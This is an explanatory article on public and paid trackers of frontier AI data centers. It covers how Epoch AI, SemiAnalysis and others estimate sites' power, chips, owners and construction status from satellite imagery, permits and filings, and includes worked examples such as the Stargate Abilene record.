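# Public trackers and databases of frontier AI data centers

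## What a data-center tracker records and in what units

A data-center tracker is a maintained catalog of data centers, free or paid, with an entry for each site or project. A typical entry gives the location, the companies involved, the project's stage and its size, usually measured in electrical power. Research groups, market analysts and energy-data firms compile these catalogs from public sources such as satellite images and permits. Some trackers focus on AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization with a free tracker, defines an AI data center as a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that runs chips specialized for AI under a common hardware owner or facility operator.

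### Why trackers exist

AI companies need space for their chips and electricity to run them, so data centers set a physical limit on computing power. Electricity is often the tighter constraint. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes companies that generated power from gas on site because they could not get grid connections fast enough. A site of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The sites Epoch AI had studied by then take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach that size, so following construction gives early notice of new computing power.

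Tracking data centers is hard because no comprehensive public register lists their locations. Power plant developers join public queues that anyone can download, but data centers have no equivalent, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, which sells data on US energy projects. US data center operators also do not have to report their electricity use in any standard form. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, notes that most hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers, publish one total for the whole company. Amazon's total could include warehouses and grocery stores as well as data centers. In April 2026 the US Energy Information Administration was running three voluntary pilot surveys, as it told Senator Elizabeth Warren (EIA, 2026). On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of data centers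 of 1 MW or more, with comments open until late January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

Developers also hide projects on purpose. According to Quartz (2026), their usual tools are shell companies, nondisclosure agreements with local officials, options that lock up land before any public review, and middlemen who negotiate for an unnamed buyer. In St. Charles, Missouri, officials signed nondisclosure agreements with a company called Spark Innovations, which reporters later linked to Google. The same reporters, whose story KCUR (2025) carried, found at least seven limited liability companies in four states that took part in the early stages of Google projects and had at least one of the same two officers. Searching county records for "Google" would miss such projects. Texas air permits likewise list OpenAI's Stargate site as "Longhorn Data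 Center", and Cleanview found 312 pages on it under that name.

### What the evidence can show

Trackers combine several kinds of evidence, each incomplete. Satellite images show land clearing, new roofs, and the cooling units, backup generators and substations around a building, but not the chips inside or who rents them. Air permits, required because diesel backup generators pollute, list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, although Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than that. Building permits and zoning files can add the address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. Utility filings and statements show how much power a site receives or has requested. Securities filings from listed developers often give the exact megawatts and timing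 of each phase. Company statements sometimes reveal the number of chips, which outsiders otherwise have to infer. The first clue often comes from local news coverage of a county meeting about a zoning change.

Company statements need the most checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows a building with unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

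A figure is more trustworthy when independent sources agree on it. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Power: capacity and consumption

Most trackers measure size in megawatts, which can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the power capacity available to servers, networking and storage. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) calls this "critical IT power". Facility power is IT power plus what the site needs for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Dividing facility power by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), usually about 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information about a site.

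Peak PUE differs from ordinary PUE, which is a ratio of energy consumed over some period, often a year. Cooling systems work hardest on hot days, so the peak ratio tends to be somewhat higher than the average one. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, and multiplying a Google site's IT power by that number would probably underestimate its peak facility power. Neither ratio measures how efficiently the chips turn electricity into computation, a limitation that Maksimov points out.

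A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has a facility power of 100 × 1.4 = 140 MW. This is its capacity, the most it can draw. Actual consumption is lower because chips sit idle and equipment goes down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80% of capacity, which would be 84 to 112 MW for this site. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 736 to 981 gigawatt-hours (GWh), the unit energy statistics usually use.

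Other publications give quite different percentages for "utilization", mostly because they divide by a different quantity. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by a data-center company, puts the load factor of data centers at 80 to 90%. Load factor is average demand divided by the highest demand the site reached, which may be well below its capacity. If the example site averages 98 MW and peaks at 115 MW, its load factor is 85%, but it uses on average only 70% of its 140 MW capacity.

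A third denominator is grid interconnection capacity, the maximum power a data center requests from its utility, including a safety margin. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers use around 50% of this capacity, while noting that the evidence is thin. If that held for the example site, its developer would have requested between 168 and 224 MW. Three databases could therefore correctly list the same site as 100 MW, 140 MW and 200 MW.

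A data center's IT power and its average draw from the grid are different quantities, even when the figures match. Patel and colleagues calculate the power for a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips, each needing 1,389 watts including its share of the servers, storage and networking, which gives 28.4 MW of IT power. They then assume the equipment runs at 80% of that and apply a PUE of 1.25. These two factors happen to cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the average draw from the grid is also 28.4 MW.

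### Chips and H100-equivalents

Power is a poor measure of how much a site can compute, so some trackers also estimate its chips. Chip counts are easy to misread. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and a server rack called the NVL72 holds 36 superchips, or 72 processors. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Counting them as superchips would double the estimate to 100,000 B200s.

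Counts of different chips also can't usefully be added together, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The H100-equivalent (H100e) instead expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. One H100e is a theoretical maximum of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the unit suits training better than inference (running a finished model for users), where 4-bit formats are more likely.

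At 1,389 watts per chip, the 100 MW example site would hold about 72,000 H100s, or 72,000 H100e. Computing capacity per megawatt varies considerably with the hardware. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, or roughly 790 H100e per megawatt. It lists Stargate Abilene at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 per megawatt. New Carlisle ranks first among known sites by power but third by computing capacity, so which AI data center is the largest depends on the unit.

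### What counts as one site, and whose it is

A campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site. Epoch AI gives a campus a single entry and does not distinguish it from a lone building. Its rule of thumb is that buildings less than about 10 km apart can count as one campus, whether or not a network connects them. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie keeps separate records for campuses and for the individual data centers on them, according to Scollard's *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*. In one of the schema's examples, developments of 50 and 30 MW appear again as 80 MW at campus level, so adding up every row would count that power twice. The number of data-center rows also doesn't give the number of data centers, because each row represents one announcement of a new building or an expansion.

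A site can also involve several companies. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI records the chip owner (the company that owns the AI hardware) and the user (the AI developer that runs its work there) in separate fields, and labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The user is harder to establish because rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71. In colocation, an operator leases space and power to other companies and may own none of the computers. Finding how much computing power OpenAI has requires the user field, because the owner field lists Abilene under Oracle.

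### From announcement to operation

In trackers, a project's status is the stage it has reached. Wood Mackenzie uses thirteen statuses, and the *Datacenter Industry Model* from the research firm SemiAnalysis uses five stages. Most schemes reduce to the stages below.

| Status | What has happened | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company or an official filing has made the project public | Press releases, filings, local news |
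| Land and permits | The developer is buying land and seeking zoning changes and permits | Property records, zoning files, air permits |
| Under construction | Crews have broken ground; later they install cooling and electrical equipment | Satellite images |
| Energized | The substation can deliver power to the buildings | Utility filings |
| Operating | Servers are running | Company statements, power-use data |
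| Abandoned | The developer has cancelled or withdrawn the project, or regulators have refused it | Permit and zoning decisions |

The early stages don't always happen in the same order. A developer using a shell company may own the land and hold permits long before it announces anything, while a newcomer seeking publicity may announce a gigawatt of capacity very early. SemiAnalysis notes that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. Trackers also draw the boundaries between stages differently. Wood Mackenzie, for example, still lists a finished building under "construction" while engineers test its equipment.

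The pipeline consists of all projects that are announced or under construction but not yet operating. Pipeline totals can combine projects at very different stages. When Pew Research Center counted more than 1,500 US data centers in development in February 2026, it merged the categories "under construction", "planned" and "land banked" from the directory Data Center Map. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, advises treating announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline, not as a forecast of near-term demand.

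A large campus can be in several stages at once because its buildings open one after another. Epoch AI's sample record for Abilene, with an as-of date of March 24, 2026, shows two buildings operating with a combined 206 MW of IT power. The as-of date is the date a figure describes, which may differ from the date the database was last updated. By November the campus had reached 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* therefore ranks sites by current power, where New Carlisle leads, and by projected power, where Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin leads with 2,263 MW expected in 2028.

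### Three families of tracker

Some trackers estimate AI computing capacity site by site. Epoch AI's free database covers 96 sites in depth. SemiAnalysis sells a model of more than 5,000 facilities, many of them not specific to AI, and compares it with shipments of AI chips. These trackers are the ones to consult for information on chips, owners and users.

Pipeline trackers such as Cleanview's and Wood Mackenzie's follow projects from the first filing onward. They list many sites that Epoch AI leaves out, since Epoch generally includes a site only once construction has started. They can also show abandoned proposals, which helps readers estimate how much of the pipeline gets built.

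General maps and registers record where data centers are, whether or not the sites contain AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists names Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Open Source Data Center Atlas, and finds that such listings vary in completeness and accuracy. Official lists tend to be narrower. For example, Virginia publishes the air permits it has issued to data centers, but these cover only one state and do not include information about chips.

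## How Epoch AI's open database selects and estimates its sites

Epoch AI has built two free databases of AI computing sites. The current one, AI data centers, opened in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. The older one, GPU Clusters, is still available to download, but Epoch AI has marked it as deprecated and directs visitors to the newer data.

### The earlier GPU Clusters database

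A GPU cluster is a large set of AI chips on one continuous campus. Epoch AI released its catalog of about 500 clusters soon after *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that analyzed them. To find the clusters, researchers searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract system names from the resulting articles. They added systems from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, then looked up each system's chips, owner and opening date by hand. For inclusion, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) requires systems that opened between 2017 and 2024 to have at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known on their opening date, and later systems to have at least 1,000 H100 equivalents.

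The database can include only what owners or journalists reveal, and some companies reveal much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 43% of Meta's computing power but less than 4% of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Only 80 of the 482 public records Epoch AI described contain a reported power capacity. For most of the others, researchers calculated the capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and by allowances for other equipment and cooling, so an exaggerated chip count in a press release would also have inflated the power figure.

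The public version anonymizes Chinese systems. Epoch AI removed their names and source links and rounded every number to one significant figure, so a cluster of 37,632 chips would appear as 40,000. It did this to protect its public sources and give owners less reason to delete information, after reports that Chinese organizations had become less open once American think tanks started writing about them. The newer database does name Chinese sites, such as Huawei's data centers in Horinger and Wuhu. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that reuses the data, counted only three Chinese sites among 86 in September 2026.

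### Why Epoch AI started again

When it launched its second database, Epoch AI said it would use satellite images and permits to verify capacity and construction progress independently. Companies build large sites in stages and don't always make clear which stage an announced number refers to. In the earlier database, GPU Clusters, each record describes a cluster on one date, and an upgrade that raises performance by more than 20% gets a new record. Adding up all the records would count the original chips twice, unless the reader uses the "Superseded by" field to remove older versions. The second database has one entry for each site, with a series of dated measurements.

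The database started with 13 large sites, all in the United States, and had 75 by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026). On November 27 it had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. By November 30 it had 99, the current count, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Half of the added power came from SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which was already in the database and rose from 946 to 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 overtook Amazon's New Carlisle campus and now ranks first by both power and computing capacity.

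### Which sites qualify

Epoch AI's methodology and the notes to its power ranking give these conditions for including a site:

- The site meets Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center, including the 10 km rule of thumb for grouping buildings.
- It started operating in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, or has yet to start.
- If it is not operating yet, construction has begun and Epoch AI thinks the project has a significant chance of being completed.
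- It will have roughly 100 MW of IT power or more when complete. For sites outside the United States the threshold is lower, which makes the database more balanced globally.

Epoch AI mostly prioritizes the sites with the most computing capacity, so a site that meets every condition may still be missing because nobody has got to it yet.

The size threshold applies to the finished site. The entry for Anthropic Lake Mariner, for example, listed 42 MW until October 31, 2026, when the figure rose to 210 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The construction rule limits the database's coverage of future sites, in practice to two or three years ahead. The 2024 cutoff keeps the focus on buildings designed for AI but excludes some older data centers that their owners may since have filled with AI chips.

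Applying the definition still takes judgment. Crusoe, which built the Stargate campus in Abilene, is also working with Microsoft on an adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The definition could arguably cover both sites, since they are adjacent and share a developer, but the Stargate entry's projected IT power of 824 MW is too low to include the Microsoft site. Epoch AI also has to decide which buildings on a campus contain AI chips. In April 2026 it removed five ordinary data centers and a tent-like building from its entry for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, on the advice of an industry expert who knew the project. This lowered the estimate for the finished campus by about 200,000 H100e, a sixth of the previous total, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

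### Finding a site and identifying its equipment

Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news, social media, other organizations' databases and its own GPU Clusters database, which already contained Abilene. It learned of some Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. The researchers knew only that these were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. Some of the buildings there looked like data centers, and a comparison with an Amazon site already identified in Indiana confirmed that they were. The team finds other sites by accident, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Prometheus in a business park.

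The Mississippi site would have been much harder to find without knowing the county. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. When searching the images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents that contain an address.

To distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory, the researchers look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are usually rectangular, with fans on top, and sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form rows of rectangular boxes beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables coming out.

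Epoch AI uses free, frequent images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. Each pixel in these images covers 10 meters. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which Epoch AI buys from an archive or orders from satellite operators. It sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out whether a building is running. Permits help with planned construction. For example, the air permit application for the first two Abilene buildings includes blueprints.

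### Estimating power from cooling equipment

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained that the team tries to estimate a data center's power first because it can then work out computing capacity and cost. There is often little direct information about power, but cooling is a useful clue. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computers' power.

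Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. These predict the capacity of a unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The IT power of the site follows from this:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. Without it, the formula would count all the heat as coming from the IT equipment and overestimate IT power. Facility power is then IT power multiplied by the peak PUE.

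Google's data center in Omaha offers a check on the first step. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. In the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is less than 1% above the prediction.

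Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice the value Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it had a reference value, such as an IT power figure based on the number of chips, and the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference. The model would probably do somewhat worse at new sites, because Epoch AI had already tuned it using the reference data.

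Epoch AI reports that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time. A site listed at 500 MW therefore has about an 80% chance of having between 357 and 700 MW. Two sites whose estimates differ by 20% could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

The largest mistake Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model.

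### From power to chips, computing capacity and cost

If a company has disclosed how many chips a site has and of what type, Epoch AI calculates the power from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, adds the remaining IT equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than counting fans, but companies often don't disclose their chips. It then has to work in the opposite direction:

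Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of the chip alone, and the server overhead accounts for the power used by the rest of the server. Epoch AI takes the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads combined. A site with 100 MW of IT power and non-Nvidia chips rated at 1,000 watts would have 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,500 chips.

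The formula only works if the type of chip is known. Epoch AI usually infers it from a separate dataset on which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site operating in early 2026. Inferring chip types this way could become circular, since Epoch AI's figures for SpaceXAI's chips come from its own analysis of that company's data centers. To avoid this, it uses only the ownership data that don't depend on the site estimates.

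Epoch AI calculates a site's computing capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the peak 8-bit performance of each, then converts the result to H100e. The error figure of 1.4 applies only to IT power, so a wrong guess about the chips adds further error to the capacity estimate. For example, on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site. The estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the power estimate hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

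Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by assuming about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. It applies the same rate whatever the hardware or opening date, so ranking the sites by cost gives the same order as ranking them by IT power. For the same reason, the estimates can't be used to compare how cheaply different companies build.

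### The Abilene record with two buildings operating

Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database's fields, includes a sample record for Abilene from when two of its eight buildings were operating. Most of the numbers follow from a few inputs.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings operational | 2 | Images, a state filing and company statements |
| IT power | 206 MW | 2 × 103 MW per building |
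| Facility power | 288 MW | 206 MW × 1.4 |
| Performance | 5.04 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second | Number of chips × performance per chip |
| Computing capacity | 254,674 H100e | 5.04 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ |
| IT hardware cost | $5.38 billion | About $26 billion per GW of IT power |
| Construction cost | $2.42 billion | About $12 billion per GW of IT power |
| Total capital cost | $7.80 billion | Sum of the two costs above |

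The row does not include the number of chips, but a reader can work it out using Nvidia's data sheet. Nvidia lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for its 72-GPU GB200 NVL72 rack, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. However, Nvidia normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and that most frontier training doesn't use. Halving the figure to remove this effect gives 5 × 10¹⁵, the same value that SemiAnalysis lists for the chip. Dividing the site's 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second by this value gives 100,800 GPUs, or exactly 1,400 racks. A reader who forgets to halve the figure will get 50,400 GPUs and may conclude that Epoch AI double-counted the chips.

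The result is 50,400 GPUs per building, close to the 50,000 that Crusoe disclosed. The power figure is also plausible. Dividing 206 MW among 100,800 GPUs gives 2,044 watts each, including a share of the servers, storage and networking, compared with 1,389 watts for an H100 on the same basis. A GPU in Abilene needs about 1.5 times the power of an H100 but has 2.5 times its peak performance.

These calculations show that the row is consistent, but its inputs could still be wrong. Crusoe supplied both the 103 MW and the number of GPUs per building. Oracle gave better support for the 103 MW figure in September 2026, when it told investors that it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The facility power works out to 144 MW per building, slightly less than the 147 MW Epoch AI settled on.

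Estimating the number of operating buildings took more interpretation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) explains each date. It considers Building 1 operational from about September 26, 2025. Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live, and an image shows neatly parked cars beside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. It uses December 24 for Building 2 because a state filing listed that as the expected completion date for the interior work, and an image from January supports this. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete by March 24 but had fewer cars next to them.

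The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles at a finished data center show little more than that staff are probably on site. In mid-April, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. It returned to its earlier estimate of two after Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operational. The images alone would not have prompted this correction.

### Three linked tables

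The database has three tables. The first has one row for each site, with its location, companies, sources and current size. The second, Timelines, has a row for each site on each recorded date, such as the Abilene row above. In the third, Chip quantities, each row covers one type of chip at one site on one date. When the database had 96 sites, it had 576 timeline rows and 248 chip rows, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Anyone can download the tables as spreadsheet files and reuse them with credit, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Most of the satellite photographs are commercial, and Globaia notes that the open license doesn't cover them.

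Each row for a site gives a running total for one type of chip, so adding all the rows together overcounts the chips. Abilene's rows for the B300, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI believes is in the six later buildings, list 100,800, 201,600 and 302,400. The site has 302,400 B300s, and adding the three rows would double that. The correct total is the sum of the latest row for each type of chip. With the 100,800 B200s in the first two buildings, Abilene has 403,200 GPUs. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they come to 1,018,696 H100e, which matches the current figure in the first table.

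The "current" values in the first table can be earlier projections, because they come from the most recent timeline row that isn't in the future, and Epoch AI writes some rows in advance. For a planned building in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI (2026) takes the construction date from a state filing and adds six months for installation and testing. When the resulting date arrives, the building will count as operating unless someone has revised the row.

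A quarter of Abilene's current 824 MW depends on a similar projection, because Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also need another seven months and open in early November. But the same timeline now puts Building 3's opening in late May, eight months after the September image. On that basis, Building 8 would have opened in the second half of November.

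The first table names an owner for 90% of sites and a user for 74%, and in the chip table the shares are 88% and 65%. These percentages include guesses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), for example, names Google DeepMind as the user but labels this as speculative, so the share of sites whose user Epoch AI is confident about must be lower than 74%. When adding up one AI developer's computing power, it makes sense to filter by confidence label and see how much the total changes.

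Power and computing capacity have no such labels, but the chip table labels each chip type and quantity as a "company disclosure" or an "estimate", with the reasoning in a notes field. According to the note for the first B300s in Abilene, the new buildings have the same design but slightly larger chillers, which suggests the same number of servers with a little more power each. Every site also links to a calculation sheet with its timeline, chip counts, cooling equipment and formulas. Readers can check there whether a power figure comes from fans, from chips or from a company.

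### What the method misses

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center design, which has no obvious fans on the outside to count. A building of this type can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, but any estimate for it has to rest on other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as computers produce more heat in the same space.

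The database also underrepresents small sites, because news coverage tends to focus on the largest projects. Many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's total AI computing power.

Forecasts depend on permits and company plans, so they are less certain than current figures. Local governments differ in what they publish, and without documents Epoch AI can say little about buildings where construction has not started. Plans also change after work begins, as when Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

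### Criticism of the image analysis

The Federation of American Scientists raised a more specific objection in a 2026 report on satellite imagery. According to the report, Epoch AI publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, and concentrates on the energy calculations that follow. The report's author worked on Epoch AI's satellite image annotations as a research fellow. The report also calls the approach "analytically rigorous and innovative".

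Epoch AI publishes more than this criticism might suggest, though the criticism may be based on an earlier version of the methodology. The current version describes and illustrates what cooling units, generators and substations look like, and Epoch AI also provides marked-up examples. Its satellite page for Abilene, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025), has separate layers for buildings, substations, on-site power, backup power and cooling. Readers can use these layers and the calculation sheet to compare the equipment in the picture with the numbers in the formula.

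But the objection is fair about classifying equipment. Epoch AI's own error at Fairwater shows how much depends on telling one kind of cooling unit from another, and a few illustrated paragraphs won't teach a newcomer to do that. The Federation's report goes further, explaining that cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that can usually be distinguished only at resolutions finer than 30 cm. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, so they can't be seen. Backup generators have no fans, which distinguishes them from cooling units, and a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Even so, the report's author, a trained image analyst, considers the skill needed a barrier for beginners.

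Colossus, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to sort the units before using either model. According to the Federation's report, Epoch AI's power estimates for the site are roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if the analyst identified every unit correctly, because satellite images don't show fan speed.

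## Paid site-level models from SemiAnalysis and other research firms

Several research firms sell catalogs of thousands of sites, often with details that no free tracker offers. They explain much less about where their numbers come from than Epoch AI does, which publishes enough about its 99 sites for readers to redo the calculations. The Datacenter Industry Model from SemiAnalysis is the most relevant to AI because it connects buildings with the chips going into them.

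### What the SemiAnalysis model contains

The SemiAnalysis model is an Excel workbook that comes with access to a dashboard. SemiAnalysis updates it every quarter and sells it separately from its newsletter, mainly to hyperscalers, investors, and makers of chips and equipment. It lists the recorded and forecast IT power of individual data centers from 2017 to 2032, with totals by site, company, and region.

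The number of facilities SemiAnalysis advertises has grown quickly. In April 2024, it claimed to track over 4,000 data centers, but gave the figure as 3,000 further down the same page. Its data then covered only 2023 to 2030. It advertised more than 5,000 facilities in August 2026 and more than 6,000 in November. Over the same three months, the number of neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) it advertised tracking site by site fell from "100+" to "20+". SemiAnalysis doesn't explain either change on the product page, so a larger count doesn't necessarily mean better coverage.

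The model's information about who uses each data center is harder to find elsewhere. For each hyperscaler, the model separates the data centers the company built from the space it leases and the GPUs it rents from other clouds, and it names the end customer. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it divides each building's power into training and inference. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain on its product page how it divides the power, and the split would be hard to observe from outside because both kinds of work can run on the same chips.

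### Following a site through five stages

SemiAnalysis places every facility in one of five stages and uses different evidence for each.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | The developer assembles parcels of land and applies for zoning changes | Property records, permits |
| Ground broken | Crews level the ground, lay foundations and put up steel | Frequent satellite images, which software checks for changes |
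| Shell and fit-out | The roof, backup generators and cooling equipment appear | Measurements from images, which give the design capacity |
| Energized | Substations and transformers start delivering power | Utility filings, power data from freedom of information requests |
| Live IT load | The operator installs its chips and runs them | Power draw, estimates of installed chips, chip shipments |

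Much of the work is finding documents. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's automated agents, which monitor thousands of websites run by local governments and utilities, some of which still publish scanned pages with handwritten exhibits. SemiAnalysis also orders satellite images of particular sites on particular days, follows construction firms and local opposition groups on social media, visits sites, and asks regulators for records that nobody has digitized. It reviews each site dozens of times a year.

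A project can enter the first stage long before anyone knows whether it will succeed. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a project usually leaves the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source, and approved permits. SemiAnalysis leaves improbable projects out of its timelines and puts most other early-stage capacity in 2028 or later, regardless of what the developer has announced.

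This matters most for campuses that open in phases. CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, with a first phase of only 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW as due in 2026. If the first phase slips, those estimates will show 24 times as much delayed capacity as there really is.

Documents can also change an estimated completion date by years. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the first power there in 2029. The original plan relied on two gas plants, each of which applied for a permit as a minor source of pollution. That category is limited to 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and state officials found that one plant could emit up to 521. Oracle then switched to fuel cells,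 but these also need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline. Satellite images would not have shown these permit and pipeline problems, though it is still unknown whether the 2029 estimate is right.

### Comparing buildings with chip shipments

SemiAnalysis also estimates how much power AI chips will need, whether or not buildings are ready for them. It forecasts shipments of each type of chip and multiplies them by the power per chip. Patel and colleagues gave a simple version in 2024. Financial analysts expected Nvidia to ship more than 3 million GPUs that year. At 1,389 watts each, these would need about 4,200 MW of IT power, nearly a tenth of the world's data center capacity at the time.

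The model then compares the power each operator's expected chips will need with the power its data centers will have. For example, an operator expecting 500,000 chips that need 2,000 watts each will need 1,000 MW. If its data centers will have only 800 MW, it can run 400,000 of the chips and has to find another 200 MW for the rest, perhaps by leasing space. The same comparison across the industry suggests what will limit AI computing next. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought it was data centers. By October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel were forecasting 50 GW of new capacity in 2027 and suggesting that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint instead (*Datacenters 2027*, 2026).

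The comparison is a useful check because a large mismatch means one of the estimates, or the operator's plan, must be wrong. A match is less informative if both sides rely on the same evidence. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated the size of OpenAI's largest planned training cluster from the buildings, generators and cooling towers under construction for it. If the model used that number for OpenAI's chips, its chip estimate would match the buildings automatically. Epoch AI avoids this problem by excluding chip ownership figures that depend on its site estimates. SemiAnalysis may do something similar, but its product page doesn't describe how.

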